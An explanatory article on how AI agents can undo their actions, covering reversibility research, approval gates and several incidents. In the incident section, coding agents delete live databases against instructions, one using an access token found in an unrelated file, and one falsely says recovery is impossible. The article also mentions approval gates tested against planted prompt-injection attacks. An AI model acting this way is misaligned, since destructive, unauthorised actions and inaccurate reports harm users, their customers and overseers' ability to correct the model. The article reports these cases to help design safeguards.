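A customer can get an old file back only if someone kept a copy and someone can restore it. Software agents can undo their work in three main ways. They can restore a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of an earlier state. They can reverse a single change with an inverse action, such as deleting a file they just created. When the earlier state can't be restored exactly, they can run a compensating transaction, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.

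miclchen's blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* describes two research systems that can undo agents' actions. SagaLLM applies Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas, a method for database jobs, to agents' plans. If a step fails, it runs compensating actions for the steps already completed. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, checks after each group of actions whether the service has improved and rolls the group back if it hasn't. It blocks destructive actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, before they run.

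Such systems are still unusual. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. They found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from mistakes in it.

### What a checkpoint leaves out

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two parts. Epistemic state is what the agent has in its context, such as its instructions and the results so far, and a program can always cut this back to an earlier point. World state is what the agent has changed outside itself, and a program can roll back only some of those changes.

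Suppose the office agent saves a checkpoint at 9:00 and pays a supplier at 9:05. If someone restores the checkpoint at 9:10, the agent's conversation and local files return to their 9:00 state, but the supplier still has the money. The agent has no memory of paying, so it may pay again. If it had sent an email, the recipient might get a second copy. According to Waghmare and Sufi, a system called ACRFence deals with this by recording irreversible effects and using the record to restrict what a restored agent may retry.

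Zhai et al. focus mainly on users who change their minds halfway through a task. If the new instructions conflict with an action the agent can compensate for but not undo, such as booking a ticket, someone has to bear the cost. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy them. A better model or planner would not change either outcome once the agent has acted.

Their algorithm looks for the earliest such conflict, returns to the point just before it, and undoes or compensates for everything the agent did afterwards. In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, it did about as well as restarting from scratch and wasted about a fifteenth as many steps.

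Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the lowest-cost choice under some assumptions, but they compare it only with returning to other single points. Suppose the agent books a venue and orders name badges, and the user then picks a different venue. The algorithm cancels the badges too, although they would still have been usable, and the printing firm loses an order. The proof allows any additive measure of cost, so a designer could include the firm's loss, but the method doesn't require it.

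### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes, published in November 2026, sort an agent's use of a tool into one of five levels before it happens:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | A recorded earlier state that the agent can write back, with no outside observers | Act, then notify |
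| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices, as with disclosed information or data destroyed for good | Never act without authorization |

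R1 has the three conditions for exact restoration given earlier: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may satisfy the first condition, but it doesn't give the agent permission to restore anything.

If an action has several effects, the worst one determines the class. Tools that the classifier doesn't recognize count as R4 unless they carry trusted annotations. An operator can move some actions to R1 by saving a copy beforehand, but the original class applies if the copy fails. Backups don't lower the class of a disclosure.

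An action's class depends on the principal, the party whose authority and means of recovery the classifier considers. In practice, this is the acting agent. Deleting a file can be R1 for an agent with access to the backup drive and R3 for an agent that has to ask an administrator.

The scheme protects other people in two ways. An action can't be R1 if an outsider has already acted on it, and changes to someone's access count as R3 even if the agent could reverse them at once. Colleagues get less protection. For example, if the office agent saves the original records before converting them, it can restore them, and no outsider has seen anything. Unless someone treats the conversion as a change in availability, it is R1, so the agent is allowed to convert the records first and notify the staff afterwards.

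Notice would help the staff a great deal, as the earlier figures showed, but an action can be R1 even if they can't restore the records without the agent. A designer could classify the action again with the clerk as the principal. The clerk would need someone else to convert the records back, so the action would be R3 for her, and the agent would have to ask first.

### How well the classes hold up

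Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect. Of the other 203, they labelled 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance.

Developers can also annotate tools, for instance to indicate that they only read data or that they may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi translated these annotations into classes for 481 tools, and 118 differed from their own draft labels. The annotations can't express compensation, so the two differed on all 13 compensable tools. The annotations would have let the agent proceed with 20 tools for which the draft labels required approval, and would have required approval for 41 that the draft labels let it use without approval.

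The second set of ratings mentioned earlier matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools. It was mostly stricter, putting 67 tools in a higher class and 6 in a lower one. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, only one kept that label. Since most of these ratings came from an AI's suggestions, they don't show which set is right, but they suggest that the "restorable" label often changes when tools are rated again.

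Waghmare and Sufi also worked out when an approval gate based on the classes would have paused the agent in 2,158 recorded runs. In 949 of these, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A simple rule requiring approval for any action that writes data would have caught 18 of these attacks, and their gate would have caught all 29.

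The difference comes entirely from web pages. A request to fetch a page can carry private data to whoever runs the site, and nobody can take that data back. The gate therefore requires confirmation before an agent that has read data contacts an unapproved address. If it had treated web visits as ordinary reading, it would also have caught 18.

In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request. Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed only one request from the harmless runs. The replay can't show whether people would have answered the requests correctly.

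### When undo erases someone else's work

Suppose a report is in state s₀. The agent changes a paragraph, producing s₁, and a colleague then adds a section, producing s₂. If the agent restores its saved copy of s₀, its return probability is 1 and the report matches the original perfectly, but the colleague's section is gone. If nobody kept a copy of s₂, she has to write the section again.

Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in other tools. In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their work, an agent recorded one change and a contributor then recorded another. The undo command went back one version, which removed the contributor's version from the current history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on disk.

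The agent created a database table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed that person's row.

A safer procedure checks that each item is still as the agent left it before restoring it. In the database tests, as with the files, this procedure kept later changes made elsewhere and did nothing to a row that someone had edited after the agent. The writers in these tests took turns, so the tests don't cover a colleague editing during the undo.

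Sometimes there is no saved copy of the other person's work. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a formatted editor. An agent that closes and reopens a tab may see the same page as before, even though the person who was writing there has lost a draft.

### Looking for a way back before acting

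*POLAR* tests a program that searches for an inverse before the agent acts. It uses a handwritten list of what each tool does and which other tools could undo it. Each possible undo step gets a score:

| How the tool's effect can be undone | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool is its exact inverse | w |
| It is reversible under some condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it | w · (1 − loss) |
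| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the list author's confidence in the entry, and the loss is what compensation fails to restore, such as a cancellation fee. The lowest-scoring step determines the score of the whole sequence, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. For example, if w is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, a cancellation scores 0.855 and the agent may make the booking. The list author sets the loss in advance, so the score doesn't depend on who would pay the fee.

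The researchers tested the program with six language models doing simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. For the shop, the two strongest lost more than 0.2. None of the six was a leading model in 2026, so these results give little reason to expect gains with today's best agents.

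It is also unclear whether the search for an inverse helped. In a separate airline test, the researchers restricted the program to exact inverses. The airline's list had none, so the program blocked nearly every change. The model gained 0.087 points with this restricted version and 0.080 with the full one, so the benefit may have come simply from blocking changes more often. The program doesn't carry out the inverse to see whether it works, and the task score doesn't measure how much harm the program prevented.

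In the shop, the program most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because these have effects outside the system. Since it allowed only actions that the agent could undo, it stopped customers from reversing their purchases by returning what they had bought.

### Showing what cannot be undone, or delaying it

An interface can also show people what an undo will cover before they rely on it. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, which shows a user side by side what the agent should change, what it must leave alone, and what the applications currently display. For example, someone can ask it to postpone a meeting and mark a flight booking as protected.

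TaskVM labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. If the user asks for a rollback, it previews which steps it would restore and marks those it can't automatically compensate for. A separate model then checks the screen to verify whether the task is complete, instead of relying on the agent's own report.

In tests that required restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in 4 of 6 trials. Two ordinary agents, which had no restore function, succeeded in none of their 8 trials. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for the better ordinary agent, and took about 2.2 times as long.

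In a study with 37 people, TaskVM increased participants' trust and their sense of control over recovery. Everyone watched replayed runs with the same outcomes under both interfaces, so the study measured how people felt, not how often they recovered. The labels also help only the person looking at the screen, so in the flight example the sister would see the warning but her brother would not.

miclchen suggests avoiding the need for undo by delaying the effects. Emails would become drafts, deleted files would go to the trash, and chat messages would wait in a queue until someone approved them. Harmless actions would go through at once, and truly irreversible ones would need individual approval. In one example, a recruiting agent prepares 17 actions during an hour of work, and a reviewer needs perhaps three to five minutes to check them. This is an estimate, not a measurement.

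Delay also causes problems. An agent that treats a delayed email as sent may write a follow-up that refers to it, and urgent messages may arrive too late. Keeping data recoverable can also go against the wishes of the people it concerns. In the recruiting example, the agent can't delete a withdrawn candidate's file until someone approves the deletion. That protects the company from a mistake, but the candidate may well want the file deleted.

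### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database, even though he had told it to make no changes without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin described what the agent told him about recovery in a post quoted in the AI Incident Database.

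In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. According to the founder's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane), the agent was working on a test system when a login failed. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume also contained PocketOS's backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the recovery.

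| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent said | Rollback was impossible and every version was gone | It had taken the most "irreversible action possible" |
| What people restored | Lemkin used the rollback, and it worked | PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup; two days after the deletion, Railway recovered the rest |
| What customers lost | Access to the data until Lemkin restored it | Three months of bookings and sign-ups over a busy weekend |

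Both agents were wrong about what people could restore. Lemkin might have given up if he had believed the agent, and he later told Fortune that he should have challenged it. An agent can therefore underestimate its own return probability as well as overestimate it, and people who rely on a low estimate may not look for a way back that exists.

If a user keeps working before noticing a problem, even a successful rollback could erase that work. According to Replit's description, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes the user's own edits, database changes and the agent's conversation.

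PocketOS's data was always recoverable. The deletion had made its ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, as Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Recovery took 30 minutes once Crane was in contact with Railway's chief executive.

But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible. By then, people had been arriving to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still being charged through a separate payment system, although their accounts no longer existed in the restored database. The later recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption, and any bookings the firms had entered in the meantime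 would have to be merged with the recovered data.

Recovery may also depend on who asks for it. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. Eleven days before his loss, another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same programming interface. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. It is unclear from the thread whether an AI agent was involved. If the disaster backups cover every customer, as Abdelwahab says, that customer's data may have been recoverable too.

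At the time, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that deleted one through the API had no undo period. Railway has since given API deletions 48 hours too. This is an improvement, but the undo period for a volume deleted on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen. The rental firms also can't undo a deletion themselves, because the account belongs to PocketOS.

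Trying to undo an error can cause new damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that, while trying to undo an error, mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Incidents like these don't show how often agents take irreversible actions. The best figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way.

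Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these judgments from the context of each call. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data directly, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. They found that Claude often overestimated human involvement. They also couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where version histories make many mistakes easy to undo. The data ends in early 2026.

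Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, the chance of making one during a whole task can be high. If calls were independent, an agent that made 100 of them would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the chance for a typical 100-call task would be lower.

The 0.8% rate is far below the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled irreversible, partly because agents use some tools much more often than others. A count of available tools is therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves. We also cannot tell from the 0.8% rate who could undo the other 99.2%.

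Undo may also matter more as people gain experience with agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users move from approving actions to watching for problems as they gain experience, and someone who steps in after an action has happened needs a way to reverse it.

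### What developers tell their models

AI companies also give their models written guidance on irreversible actions. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, includes the reversibility of a harm as part of its severity. The January 2026 version says Claude should be especially careful with destructive actions, because a pause for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 versions, says models should limit side effects and look for plans that are easy to reverse, such as copying a file before editing it.

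Both documents ask models to consider harm to third parties. The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. However, whoever confirms a risky action is normally the user or the business running the agent. A rental customer whose booking is in the database has no part in that decision.

Agents can also break written rules. Cursor's agent had an instruction never to run destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user asked for them, and it quoted this rule after deleting PocketOS's data. Crane concludes that the services that agents use have to enforce such limits, through narrower access tokens and confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. Railway's 48-hour delay is one such limit, since it applies whether or not the agent follows its instructions.
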